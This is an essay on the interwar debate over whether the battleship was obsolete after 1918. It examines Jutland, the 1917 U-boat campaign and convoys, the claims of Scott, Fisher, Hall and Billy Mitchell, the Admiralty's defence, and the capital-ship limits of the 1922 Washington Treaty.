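# Doubts about the battleship after 1918 and the naval limits of 1922

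## Capital ships, the war at sea and the limits of 1922

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty at Washington that limited their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the largest and most heavily gunned warships of the period. Battlecruisers carried battleship guns but gave up armour for speed. The Americans, British and Japanese agreed to scrap many capital ships, and all five powers accepted fixed ratios between their fleets and a ten-year pause in most new building. The war had ended a little over three years earlier. During it the great battle fleets had met once, without a clear result, while German submarines had brought Britain close to defeat. Many politicians and journalists, and some naval officers, had come to doubt that the battleship still decided wars at sea.

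The treaty needed a definition of a capital ship that designers could not easily evade. For ships built after 1922, it defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre (bore width) of more than 8 inches. Displacement is the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. The treaty's text is in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

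### Mahan and the battle fleet

Navies measured themselves by these ships largely because of Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer who wrote *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890). His subject was command of the sea, the ability to use the sea for trade and troops while denying it to an enemy. According to *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993), Mahan argued that sea trade produced the wealth that paid for wars. Capturing merchant ships one at a time would not cut off that wealth; only an "overbearing power on the sea" could, by driving the enemy's shipping off it. A navy gained that power by beating the enemy's main fleet, so it ought to keep its strongest ships together and seek that battle. Afterwards the enemy's merchant ships would either stay in port or be captured at sea.

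Mahan's opponents included a French school around Admiral Hyacinthe Aube, which wanted to attack trade directly without first fighting a fleet battle. Mahan granted that raids on trade hurt, but called reliance on them "a most dangerous delusion", since a navy that scattered its warships to hunt merchantmen would lose them one by one to the enemy's concentrated fleet. He thought the weaker side could instead keep its fleet safe in harbour, forcing the stronger navy to maintain a long and expensive blockade. Germany tried both between 1914 and 1918, but its raiders were submarines, which could hide from the battle fleet that Mahan had expected to destroy them.

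He also held that new machinery changed tactics but not strategy. The dispute after the war was mainly about whether this was still true of the submarine and the aeroplane.

Gunnery gave navies another reason to count ships. In *The Results and Effects of the Battle of Jutland*, a 1921 analysis, the American naval officer Frost reports a rule generally accepted at the US Naval War College that the damage a fleet inflicts grows with the square of its numbers. By that rule, seven ships against four are worth 49 against 16, or roughly three to one. Because a modest lead in ships becomes a large lead in fighting power, navies had reason to argue over a few percentage points in a ratio.

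### Jutland

From 1914 the British Grand Fleet, based in Scotland and Orkney, controlled the exits of the North Sea and cut Germany off from ocean trade. The German High Seas Fleet was too weak to fight the entire Grand Fleet at once. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who took command of the German fleet early in 1916, hoped to lure out and destroy part of the British fleet, then fight the rest on more even terms. On 31 May he sent five battlecruisers under Vice-Admiral Franz Hipper towards the Skagerrak, off Denmark, and followed with his main force. British codebreakers had read enough German wireless traffic to know that an operation was coming, and Admiral Sir John Jellicoe had taken the Grand Fleet to sea the evening before.

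| | British present | British sunk | German present | German sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts (modern battleships) | 28 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Older battleships | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Battlecruisers | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Armoured cruisers | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Light cruisers | 26 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Destroyers and torpedo boats | 78 | 8 | 61 | 5 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ships | 151 | 14 | 99 | 11 |
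| Men killed | | 6,094 | | 2,551 |

Counts of the dead vary a little. The figures that Frost reproduces come to 6,447 British and 2,586 German.

Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty, scouting ahead of Jellicoe with six battlecruisers and four fast battleships, met Hipper first. The first shots came at 3.48 in the afternoon at a range of 18,500 yards, more than ten miles, according to Beatty's report in Jellicoe's official despatch, *Action in the North Sea* (1916). Within forty minutes two British battlecruisers had blown up, the *Indefatigable* with the loss of 1,017 men and the *Queen Mary* with the loss of 1,266. Beatty then sighted Scheer's whole fleet, turned north, and drew it towards Jellicoe, who was forming his battleships into a single line across the German path. A third British battlecruiser, the *Invincible*, blew up as the main fleets came into contact.

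At 6.35 Scheer, under fire from ships his gunners could hardly see, ordered every vessel to reverse course at once and disappeared into the mist. About twenty minutes later he turned back and ran into the British line a second time. By 7.15 nearly all of Jellicoe's battle fleet was firing, mostly at 9,000 to 12,000 yards, and the Germans could see little except gun flashes. Scheer ordered another reversal. To cover it he sent his damaged battlecruisers straight at the British and ordered his torpedo boats to attack.

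The first wave of boats fired eleven torpedoes. Jellicoe turned his battleships away from them by 22.5 degrees, then by another 22.5. This made each torpedo approach its target from behind, so that it reached the line slow and near the end of its run, if it reached it at all. Lookouts could see the tracks and captains steered clear, so no ship was hit in that attack or the two that followed. When Jellicoe turned back towards the enemy at 7.35, smoke, mist and failing light had hidden the Germans, and nobody had told him how completely they had reversed course.

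Officers and journalists argued over Jellicoe's turn for years afterwards. His critics thought he had thrown away the one good chance of the war. In his defence, long trials had recommended the manoeuvre, and most of his own destroyers were not yet in position to break up the attack. Nearly all of Scheer's battleships had also completed their reversal by 7.20, about a minute before Jellicoe began his turn, so a British fleet that held its course would have been chasing an enemy it could not see. The turn probably reduced Jellicoe's chances, though it is hard to say by how much. But a few dozen small craft, without scoring a hit, had made the strongest battle fleet in the world turn away at the moment of its greatest advantage.

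Jellicoe would not risk a night action between fleets. He steered south, meaning to stay between Scheer and the German bases and resume the battle at dawn. Scheer crossed behind him in the dark, broke through the light forces at the rear of the British fleet, and got home.

Both sides claimed victory. Frost, weighing sunk ships, damaged ships and trained men together, put British losses at about 1.75 times German losses. The British had also begun with about 1.75 times the German strength, so the ratio between the two fleets did not change. The blockade continued. No dreadnought on either side had sunk, which was evidence both that the type was tough and that battleships had difficulty destroying one another. The German battlecruiser *Seydlitz* was hit by 21 heavy shells and a torpedo and still reached port.

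Scheer took the High Seas Fleet out again on 19 August 1916 and once more in October. On the August sortie he avoided the Grand Fleet, while German submarines sank two British light cruisers. Jellicoe and the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, agreed afterwards that the battle fleet should not go far south without enough destroyers to screen it unless the need was pressing. Frost judged that this made it practically impossible to bring the Germans to battle. Each fleet now stayed out of the waters where the other had the advantage, and the submarine had done much to determine which waters those were.

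Both sides of the later debate could cite Scheer. His official report on the battle called the large warship "the foundation of sea power" and asked for bigger guns, more speed and better armour. In a report of 4 July 1916, which Frost also quotes, he told his superiors that even the most favourable battle would not force Britain to make peace, and that only submarines could do so, by attacking its trade.

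### The submarine campaign of 1917

Germany had tried this twice already and stopped both times under American protest. International rules required a warship to stop a merchant vessel, search it and ensure the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do so was an easy target, and it had no room for prisoners. On 1 February 1917 Germany abandoned the rules and began sinking merchant ships without warning, with 105 submarines ready for service. According to 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016), German planners had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of British shipping a month for six months would force Britain to surrender before American troops could make a difference.

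The same encyclopedia gives the monthly tonnage that submarines sank, Allied and neutral, as each side reckoned it:

| 1917 | German count (gross tons) | British count (gross tons) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 520,412 | 497,095 |
| March | 564,497 | 553,189 |
| April | 860,334 | 867,834 |
| May | 616,316 | 589,603 |
| June | 696,725 | 674,458 |
| July | 555,514 | 545,021 |
| August | 472,372 | 509,142 |

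Other tallies differ again. The historian Holger Herwig has 458 ships of 841,118 tons for April. All of them make April the worst month.

The British figures average about 621,000 tons a month over the first six months, so the submarines reached the number in the plan, but Britain did not surrender. This is partly because the plan concerned British ships, whereas the table includes ships of all countries. Sir Richard F. Crawford, British Commercial Attaché at Washington, gave President Woodrow Wilson a breakdown of losses from the start of February to 20 June, in which British shipping made up 1.8 million of the 2.93 million tons lost, or about three-fifths. The campaign also brought the United States into the war on 6 April, and with it American destroyers.

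But the submarine danger was real. In the second quarter of 1917, according to the official returns in Frost, Allied and neutral fleets lost 2.24 million tons to all causes, while British yards built 249,000 tons. Submarine attacks on shipping also reduced Britain's reserve of fuel oil, normally enough for five or six months, to about eight weeks. For a time the Admiralty had to limit the speed of its oil-burning warships, including those in the Grand Fleet.

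The remedy was convoy, and from late April the British began escorting inbound merchant ships across the danger zone in groups. A group of twenty ships is scarcely easier to find than one, so submarine captains who had been meeting a steady stream of single ships now found long stretches of empty sea. Those who did find a convoy had to attack it near destroyers armed with depth charges, bombs that explode underwater at a chosen depth.

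Escorts were scarce, and the battle fleet had many of them. According to the official tables of the *Convoy System*, the Grand Fleet had 99 of the about 280 destroyers in home waters in April 1917. On an average day, 50 of the 99 were in harbour in case the German fleet came out, and another 21 were under repair. As Atlantic convoys grew, the number of destroyers and smaller vessels escorting them through the danger zone rose from 48 in July to 116 in November.

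The same tables give monthly results. Two trial convoys in May brought in 28 ships without loss. In September, 1,075 ships sailed in Atlantic convoys and 7 were lost. From May to November there were 4,083 sailings and 52 losses, about 1.3 per cent, including ships that had straggled from their convoys or already left them. These figures somewhat overstate the protection convoys gave, since submarines turned to easier targets. An American naval report on December's losses, in the collection of the Naval History and Heritage Command, credits convoy with the fall in sinkings in the western approaches to Britain, but also describes submarines working close inshore by day. Escorted coastal convoys dealt with much of that problem in 1918.

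Destroyers, depth charges, mines, patrol aircraft and better organisation beat the U-boats. Capital ships had no direct part in this, but their indirect part is harder to settle. Frost blamed the crisis of 1917 on the failure to win at Jutland in 1916, because he thought a victory there would have let the Royal Navy close the submarines' exits with mines and enter the Baltic. Scheer described the High Seas Fleet in the last years of the war as the hilt of a weapon and the U-boat as its blade. A follower of Mahan could accept all of this and conclude that Britain had needed a more decisive battle, while a sceptic could reply that Britain had nearly lost despite having far more battleships than Germany.

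### The building programmes, 1916 to 1921

Governments kept ordering battleships despite these doubts. Congress had passed the largest programme in August 1916, about three months after Jutland: ten battleships, six battlecruisers and many smaller vessels. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an essay by a specialist blogger, describes the programme's aim as parity with Britain. During the war, American yards turned to destroyers and merchant ships, which the submarine campaign had made urgent, so work on most of the sixteen capital ships began only after the armistice. By then, some Americans were discussing a further programme that would put their navy clearly ahead of Britain's.

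Japan was working towards an "eight-eight fleet" of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, which would have threatened British and American possessions in East Asia.

The Royal Navy still had the largest fleet, but its ships were ageing. *Hood* was its only capital ship whose design took account of Jutland, and the American and Japanese ships on order would be newer and in many cases carry heavier guns. In 1920 the British government adopted the one-power standard, which called for a navy at least as strong as that of any other single power. Even this lower standard required new ships if the Americans finished theirs, and the Admiralty asked for eight. The government was deep in war debt, and newspapers and some admirals were asking whether the battleship had a future. The government still ordered four battlecruisers in October 1921. Builders had not laid any of the keels when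 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Conference on 12 November.

### The treaty's terms for capital ships

Hughes proposed an immediate stop to building, and the treaty signed three months later kept most of that plan. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships each power could own as it replaced its old ones, and listed the ships each could keep in the meantime.

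| | Ceiling on replacement tonnage | Ratio | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 22 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 |

The treaty therefore promised parity between Britain and the United States only in the future. In 1922 the British list came to 580,450 tons and the American to 500,650. The British advantage lay mostly in older ships, and it would shrink to about 33,000 tons once both navies had completed the new ships the treaty allowed. By the War College's rule of squares, Japan's ratio of three to five with the United States was worth nine to twenty-five in battle, or a little over a third. The rule assumes that both fleets arrive complete, and the United States could not count on that if its fleet had to cross the Pacific.

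No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, was allowed because it already existed. Tonnage was measured as "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing traces this measure to the Americans, whose ships needed fuel for the Pacific and would have had to give up guns or armour if fuel had counted towards the limit.

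The three largest navies had to dispose of all their other capital ships, finished or unfinished. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the owner had to strip out the guns, turret machinery, fire-control instruments, ammunition and wireless, and remove either the side armour or the engines. Within eighteen months it had to sink the hull, break it up, or convert it to a target, and no navy could keep more than one target ship at a time. Of the sixteen American capital ships of 1916, three entered service as battleships and two became aircraft carriers under a special clause.

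The building holiday barred the powers from laying down new capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, with specified exceptions. Britain could build two ships within the new limits and would scrap four old ships when the new ones were ready. The United States could finish two battleships already under construction in exchange for two older ones. France and Italy, whose fleets were small and out of date, could start new ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931. Any power could also replace a ship lost by accident. After the holiday, the powers could replace ships only as they reached twenty years of age.

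The treaty came into force in August 1923 and ran until 31 December 1936. It would continue after that unless one of the five powers gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. There were no inspectors, but each government undertook to tell the others when it laid down a replacement and to supply the ship's dimensions and tonnage. This did not depend entirely on trust, since a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide. Tonnage was easier to misstate, and Naval Gazing reports that Japan cheated extensively on it in later years.

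Two provisions suggest what the negotiators thought of the capital ship. Navies could not generally improve the guns or side armour of the capital ships they kept, but they could add up to 3,000 tons to each for defence against aircraft and submarines. The permitted additions were thicker decks and hull bulges, which are compartments along the hull that absorb a torpedo's explosion. The powers also agreed to hold a conference after eight years to consider whether "technical and scientific developments" called for changes. Delegates evidently took the new weapons seriously, but they also expected battleships to be worth protecting and replacing well into the 1930s.

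Historians have usually explained Britain's consent to the limits agreed at Washington in 1922 by its lack of money. Gamble puts more weight on the Cabinet's loss of faith in the battleship. He argues that ministers no longer believed it was the final arbiter of war at sea, and so could overrule their admirals. If this is right, and is also true of the other governments, the powers gave up less than it appears, because they already half expected battleships to lose their value. The people who decided to negotiate should then have expressed these doubts in the records before they made that decision, and should have been fairly relaxed about a few ships more or less. Ministers who still thought the battleship decisive would have fought over every ship and needed some other reason to sign.

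## The case that the battleship was finished

Admiral Sir Percy Scott, who had spent most of his career improving British naval gunnery, declared the battleship obsolete two months before the war began. Scott (1919), in *Fifty Years in the Royal Navy*, summarises his letter to *The Times* of 4 June 1914. He wrote that Britain had enough battleships and should spend the money for new ones on submarines and aircraft. Aeroplanes would find any fleet at sea, and submarines could attack it in daylight, even in harbour unless the harbour was a very safe one. If war came with a country within submarine range, he expected both sides to lock up their battleships, while enemy submarines came to the British coast and destroyed everything they could see. *The Submarine's Part*, a cabled summary in a New Zealand newspaper, adds that he compared the submarine to the motor-car, which had driven horses from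 the streets.

Five admirals replied in print. Lord Charles Beresford thought that submarines could operate only by day and that a machine gun could put one out of action. Sir Francis Bridgeman, a former First Sea Lord (the professional head of the navy), called submarines "inaccurate and undeveloped weapons". The *Spectator* dismissed the letter's argument as an illusion, and the *Manchester Guardian* called such fancies out of place coming from an expert gunner. In September 1914 one German submarine sank three British armoured cruisers in a morning.

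Scott correctly foresaw that the battle fleets would spend most of the war in harbour and that submarines would attack British shipping. He was too early in expecting aircraft to find fleets at sea, since at Jutland two fleets with 250 ships between them lost each other in the mist. After the war he wrote that he had thought the battleship dead in 1914 and thought her "more dead now".

German submarines had sunk half a dozen old battleships but no modern ones, which was awkward for his case. In an interview in the Manawatu Herald's *Battleship or Submarine?* (1921), he responded that British torpedoes had been duds that ran under their targets or failed to explode, and that German submarine officers had lacked the skill to enter Scapa Flow, the Grand Fleet's base in Orkney, and sink the battleships there. This may be partly true, but it also let him blame every failure of the submarine on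 its users. He also argued more generally that the projectile always beats the defence in the end, and he expected torpedoes to carry a ton of explosive before long.

Lord Fisher went further. As First Sea Lord he had given Britain the *Dreadnought*, which made all earlier battleships out of date in 1906, so readers had some reason to listen when he turned against battleships. His letters to *The Times* in the autumn of 1919 survive in cabled summaries. According to *Waste in the Navy*, he wrote in September that half the fleet was already obsolete and that progress with oil fuel and internal combustion engines would soon finish the rest. By the end of October he thought only submersibles would be of any use in a future war. "Why keep any of the present lot?" he asked, as the Dominion printed it in *Navies of the Future* (1919). Apart from submarines, he wanted only the naval side of the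 air force, at a cost of a few million pounds. In November, according to the Dominion's *Navies Obsolete* (1919), he predicted that swarms of cheap aircraft with small crews would knock out the existing fleet and make an invasion of England practicable. He had given three different reasons for scrapping the navy in about ten weeks, and the summaries contain no figures beyond that rough cost. *A Caustic Critic*, a hostile editorial, complained that he scorned the rapier and used the bludgeon.

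### The argument from trade

Rear-Admiral Sydney Hall made a more careful case in *The Times* in December 1920, under the heading "Our Obsolescent Navy". According to *Submarine Menace*, he had run the British submarine service during the war. Gamble recounts that Hall began from the Admiralty's own words. A 1910 memorandum had warned that the serious danger to Britain was the interruption of its trade, not invasion, and Jellicoe had since said that the submarine campaign brought the country closer to ruin than it had been for 200 years. Hall expected future submarines to have much greater range and to carry guns able to sink merchant ships. He concluded that against these submarines "capital ships can do nothing to assist in the protection of trade."

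He illustrated the danger with the *Emden*, a German cruiser that raided shipping in the Indian Ocean in 1914. Everyone knew how much trouble the navy had had catching one such ship, he wrote, and next time it might face a squadron of *Emdens* that could submerge. The Dominion's *Naval Warfare* (1920) quotes him as calling the Grand Fleet "impotent" while Britain was close to disaster. According to the same summary, he reported a firm belief that Germany would have won if its submarines had attacked warships instead of merchant ships. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the Grand Fleet was doing nothing to save Britain, Germany would have gained little by sinking it.

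Charles Domville-Fife, a former naval officer who had hunted submarines, also expected submarines to become larger and faster. In *Submarines and Seapower* (1919), which Gamble summarises, he predicted that they would attack in groups, closing on a heavily armed ship from two or more directions at once. He expected navies to respond with special craft carrying depth charges and hydrophones (underwater microphones), and thought it would become a rule that battleships never sailed without destroyers. His forecast implied that battleships would cost more to use, but it fell well short of Fisher's demand to scrap them.

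In the United States, Admiral William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in European waters, published an account of the crisis of 1917. According to The Spectator (1920), Sims found on reaching England that Germany would win unless the Allies countered the submarines much more effectively. His account supported Hall's view of the danger to trade.

Rear-Admiral William Fullam, who had commanded American ships in the Pacific, once considered the aeroplane little more than a scout. *The Three Plane Navy*, by theleansubmariner, reprints a 1942 newspaper article in which he describes changing his mind. Soon after the armistice, about 220 army aircraft flew over his flagship at San Diego for an hour or two and all landed safely. He came to want a "three-plane navy", strong above, on and below the surface. He later told a congressional committee that Britain, with 24 battleships, nine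 battlecruisers, 100 destroyers and 5,000 anti-submarine craft, could not command the sea around its own islands against a few submarines.

Fullam nevertheless wanted the United States to keep the battleships it had. He opposed building more, and he praised the Washington Conference for stopping construction, because sixteen more battleships would have left even less money for aircraft and submarines. Someone who believed this would not have seen the limits as a sacrifice. But Fullam had retired in 1919, and much of what he said about battleships dates from after the treaty.

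### Sinking the ship, using it and paying for it

The sceptics moved freely between three claims: that an enemy could sink a battleship, that a battleship could not do its job, and that the money would buy more security elsewhere. Any of these could be true without the others. A ship that nobody can sink may still be useless if the enemy can win without fighting it. Infantry are easy to kill, but armies have kept them because they can do things that nothing else can. The U.S. Naval Institute (1925) published a version of this last point after the bombing trials, arguing that bombers could wipe out a brigade of dummy soldiers faster than they had sunk an anchored, undefended battleship, yet nobody would then call infantry obsolete.

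The war gave the sceptics little evidence that modern battleships were easy to sink, since neither the guns at Jutland nor submarines had sunk one. Scott and Fisher based their argument on how they expected torpedoes and bombs to develop, and they might well have been right, but the results at Jutland were not evidence for it.

Jutland supported the sceptics' doubts that battleships could seek out and destroy an enemy fleet, since the threat of torpedoes held Jellicoe back both during the battle and afterwards. It did not support doubts about their ability to maintain a blockade, which the Grand Fleet did throughout the war. The U-boat campaign was much better evidence for the sceptics, because it showed that a superior battle fleet was not enough to secure the use of the sea. Hall's claim that capital ships did nothing for trade goes further than this evidence. It assumes that destroyers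 could have escorted convoys just as safely without the Grand Fleet behind them, which the war never tested.

The events of 1917 supported a limited version of the financial case against the battleship. Britain had battleships to spare and was desperately short of escorts, so the next million pounds was better spent on destroyers, but this did not show that Britain could have done without the battleships it already had. Captain Alfred Dewar, who answered Scott in *Battleship or Submarine?*, accused him of confusing whether the country could afford battleships with whether submarines could replace them. Scott had earlier been more cautious about the expense. In July 1914, according to *Naval Affairs* (1914), in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper, he warned that submarines would not make defence cheaper, because the country would need so many of them.

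### Mitchell's thousand bombers

Brigadier-General William "Billy" Mitchell, assistant chief of the US Army Air Service, put a number on the claim about money. He told a House subcommittee early in 1921 that the country could build and operate 1,000 bombers for about the price of one battleship, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Spirit of Billy Mitchell* records. On 20 February the New York Herald printed a comparison along these lines:

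| | Battleship | Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $45,000,000 | $44,000 |
| Speed | 21 knots (about 24 mph) | 120 mph |
| Hits | 11.2% at 15,000 yards | 41.8% from 6,000 feet |
| Reach | 20 miles | 500 miles |

Dividing $45 million by the price of a bomber gives 1,023 bombers. Buying that many would leave almost nothing to operate them, although Mitchell had promised that the money would cover both.

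The comparison of reach sets a gun's range against the distance an aeroplane can fly, but a battleship can carry its guns across an ocean. The figure of 500 miles for the bomber also looks too generous. *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (Correll, 2008) gives the new Martin MB-2, the best bomber available to Mitchell, a cruising range of 558 miles. Even with no fuel in reserve, it could attack only targets within about 280 miles of its airfield. Such aircraft could defend a coast that had enough airfields along it, but they could not escort a convoy to Europe or fly from California to protect the Philippines.

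Mitchell knew this, and in 1919 he had asked for two aircraft carriers with flight decks 900 feet long. But the *Herald* put the cost of one carrier, with a squadron of bombers, spares and supplies for 100 hours of flying, at $8 million, so the price of a battleship would buy five. If each carried thirty bombers, there would be 150 bombers instead of the thousand.

The comparison between 1,000 aircraft and one battleship also leaves out crews. Mitchell gathered 150 aircraft and 1,000 people for the trials of 1921, and the pilots needed long training because none of them knew how to sink a ship, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Billy Mitchell Sinks the Ships*. At the same rate, 1,000 aircraft would need about 6,700 people, roughly eight times the 840 officers and men that Scott allowed for a battleship. The whole Air Service had only 15,875 people by the middle of 1919,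 according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of Mitchell's campaign.

Aircraft also wore out sooner than battleships. The Washington Treaty assumed that a battleship would last twenty years. If a bomber lasted four years, which is only an illustrative guess, the government would have to buy the thousand bombers five times in that period, for a total of about $220 million at the *Herald*'s price.

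The hit rate is the weakest figure in the table. The Air Service based it on 251 bombs dropped from 6,000 feet, according to a diagram in the same newspaper. Of these, 55 were direct hits and another 50 fell close enough to count as destructive. Direct hits alone come to 22 per cent. When naval aircraft dropped 80 dummy bombs at the old radio-controlled battleship *Iowa* in June 1921, they scored two direct hits, or 2.5 per cent, and nobody was shooting at them. Bombs that explode in the water beside the hull can also sink a ship, so 2.5 per cent understates the danger. But the rate of direct hits can vary ninefold with the target and the conditions, which makes the estimate a poor basis for a budget.

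Scott's own calculation had similar faults. He estimated that a battleship costing £8 million carried about 100,000 pounds of high explosive in its shells, and that ten three-ton aeroplanes could carry as much. Each aeroplane would have needed to carry 10,000 pounds, well over its own weight, whereas the MB-2 could carry 3,000. He also left out the upkeep of his carriers and aircraft because he assumed they would cover it by carrying passengers in peacetime.

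Even after these corrections, the comparison still counts partly against the battleship. Its price left out the destroyers that had to guard it, a practice Scott described as treating it "as if it were made of glass". Thirty-four Martins could lift his 100,000 pounds, and at the *Herald*'s price they would cost $1.5 million. The thousand bombers were a slogan, but a few hundred with proper crews and airfields might have been good value for coastal defence. Mitchell wanted to take that task from the navy more than any other, and a large share of a shrinking defence budget went with it. But even he told Congress that he was not recommending abandoning battleships "at present".

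### The suppressed record of Jutland

The British Admiralty had to answer the sceptics while losing an argument about its own honesty. In February 1919 Jellicoe published a book defending his caution at Jutland. The same month Carlyon Bellairs, a former naval officer and Member of Parliament, published an eleven-point indictment of how the navy had prepared for and fought the battle. Beatty's supporters were soon publicly attacking Jellicoe for his caution, while Jellicoe's supporters attacked Beatty for failing to keep his commander informed of where the Germans were.

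An agreed account might have calmed this down. In January 1919 the First Sea Lord, Sir Rosslyn Wemyss, had told Captain J. E. T. Harper to compile a chronological record of the battle from official documents. According to Gamble, Harper finished in October, days before Beatty succeeded Wemyss, and the deputy chief of the naval staff left Beatty to decide whether to approve it. Walter Long, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), promised the House of Commons he would publish it.

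Beatty disputed Harper's charts and thought the record too critical of the battlecruisers he had commanded. Harper made the changes Beatty ordered, but Long then told him to cancel them because they seemed unfair to Jellicoe. A compromise version went to the printers in May 1920, but Beatty wanted to add a preface, which Jellicoe called "distinctly inaccurate as to facts". In August the publishers of the official war history asked Long to withhold the record because it would hurt their sales. Long and Beatty agreed, and gave it to the official historian, Sir Julian Corbett, as material for his own book.

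One of the two admirals whose conduct was in question had used his office to alter the evidence, which had then disappeared. In November and December members of the Commons repeatedly demanded publication and asked why the government was suppressing the record. Wemyss publicly attacked Long's integrity. *The Times* and the *Daily Mail*, both owned by Lord Northcliffe, criticised Jellicoe for his handling of the battle and Beatty for his handling of the report.

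This dispute had little to do with whether battleships were obsolete. Harper had recorded where ships were and what they did, and Beatty's changes did not affect the case for submarines or aircraft. But the Admiralty was asking the country to accept its reading of the war and pay for new ships on that basis. In July 1920, while the preface was in dispute, Beatty had called for four new capital ships in 1921 and four more in 1922. His critics could now say that if the Admiralty would not publish the facts of its largest battle, it was a poor judge of that battle's lessons. Gamble thinks the quarrel deepened the government's loss of faith in the battleship. The attacks in Parliament and the newspapers show that the Admiralty's public standing suffered, but they are weaker evidence of what ministers thought.

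The *Spectator* and the *Manchester Guardian* had both ridiculed Scott's letter in 1914, but in 1920 they joined the campaign against the capital ship, along with the Labour *New Statesman* and the Liberal *Nation*. Hansard's *Capital Ships* records that on 6 December the Admiralty told the Commons that nothing had happened to alter its opinion of capital ships. Hall's articles began to appear four days later. On 14 December *The Times* reported that the government had given in to the demand for an investigation before it built any more capital ships. The Cabinet-level inquiry, under the senior minister Andrew Bonar Law, began that month.

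## The case that the battleship still ruled the sea

In December 1920 the Admiralty said that nothing had altered its opinion of capital ships. A committee of its own officers had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. Hansard (1919) records that Walter Long asked this committee, which was led by Admiral Phillimore and became known as the Post-War Questions Committee, to judge the "uses and values" of each type of warship by the experience of the war and to advise on what the navy needed from each. According to Gamble, its interim report of December 1919 concluded that "nothing has happened to displace the Battleship from her position". Its final report, in March 1920, held that aircraft could not threaten the capital ship until they improved more than seemed probable in the near future.

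Rear-Admiral Herbert Richmond, a naval historian and President of the Royal Naval College at Greenwich, thought the committee had "merely made statements, assertions" and had not examined the war to see what influence the big ship had had. When Beatty asked him in November 1920 for arguments to show that battleships were necessary, Richmond wrote in his diary that this was the wrong way to investigate, since the aim should be to find out what was right. He did not oppose battleships, though he expected the fleet of 1930 to have very few of them and many cruisers. His complaint seems fair, because the war had limited how battleships could be used. After Jutland the Admiralty itself had agreed to keep the battle fleet out of the southern North Sea unless it had enough destroyers.

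Long told the Commons on 17 March 1920 that the theory of the big ship's decline had not "one shadow of foundation" (Hansard, 1920). He said that his naval advisers rejected it and that every country that wanted a strong navy was laying down big ships. Britain was an exception, since the estimates he was presenting contained no money for new ones. He also argued that the navy could not train its officers and men properly without big ships, though this is more a reason to keep some than to build new ones.

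He was more careful about how long this would last. The navy needed the big ship "at all events for some time to come", and he told the supporters of air power that their developments had not come yet. An Admiralty memorandum of the same month allowed that the battleship might one day become a semi-submarine or even a flying type, according to the Rangitikei Advocate and Manawatu Argus' *The British Navy* (1920). On this view a capital ship was whatever could beat everything else at sea, and that was the battleship until something else could beat it. Leopold Amery, who spoke for the Admiralty in the Commons in 1921, said that the day of "capital aircraft" or the "capital submarine" had not come, according to The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921).

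### Jellicoe's seventeen years

Jellicoe gave fuller reasons in a report on naval defence, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in October 1919 as *The Battleship*. He described fifty years of competition between the ship and the weapons meant to destroy it. Explosive shells had led to armour, and torpedoes to nets, more watertight compartments, internal bulkheads and finally bulges. Mines had led to paravanes, which were towed devices that cut mooring wires. Aircraft were now leading to thicker decks, anti-aircraft guns and aircraft carried with the fleet. Enthusiasts for each new weapon had announced the end of the battleship, but designers had altered the ship instead of abandoning it.

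He then turned this into a rule for when to stop building capital ships. Each took about two years to build and was effective for perhaps fifteen, so a government ordering one had to look seventeen years ahead. He saw no prospect that submarines or aircraft would defeat the capital ship in that time. He concluded that Britain should keep building them until some other weapon "permanently renders them inefficient".

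The history is evidence that designers could adapt, but each change added expense. By 1919 a battleship needed a screen of destroyers, gear against mines and its own air cover, which made it a more expensive way of bringing heavy guns to a battle. The rule also put the whole burden of proof on the battleship's critics, and nobody could supply that proof in peacetime. The Spectator (1921) dismissed the official theory as little more than an admission that everyone now had doubts and nobody would take responsibility for scrapping the ship.

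### Why smaller ships needed battleships behind them

The defenders had a better argument, which did not require battleships to fight much. An essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute some months after the launch of the British battleship *Nelson* in September 1925 sets it out most fully. During the war, armed liners patrolling between Shetland and Norway closed the northern approaches to Germany. Any large warship could have destroyed them, but according to the essay only submarines ever troubled them, because the Grand Fleet was ready to support them. Germany could not break the blockade without first beating the Grand Fleet, which it was too weak to do.

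Convoys also depended on battleships for protection. Destroyers could fight submarines, and cruisers could fight light raiders, but a single enemy battleship in the Atlantic could destroy a convoy and any cruisers guarding it. The Allies stationed American battleships off Ireland in case German battlecruisers broke out. The essay extends the argument to aircraft carriers, which would also need battleships within reach if enemy ships caught them. Weaker ships could therefore do their work only with the support of battleships, the strongest ships on the surface.

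This is a good answer to Hall's claim that capital ships did nothing for trade. It was borne out in February 1941, when the German battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* found an Atlantic convoy but turned away because the old British battleship *Ramillies* was escorting it. But the argument applies only to enemies that a battleship can fight. The Grand Fleet gave no protection against the U-boats of 1917, and the navy had to take destroyers from other duties to deal with them.

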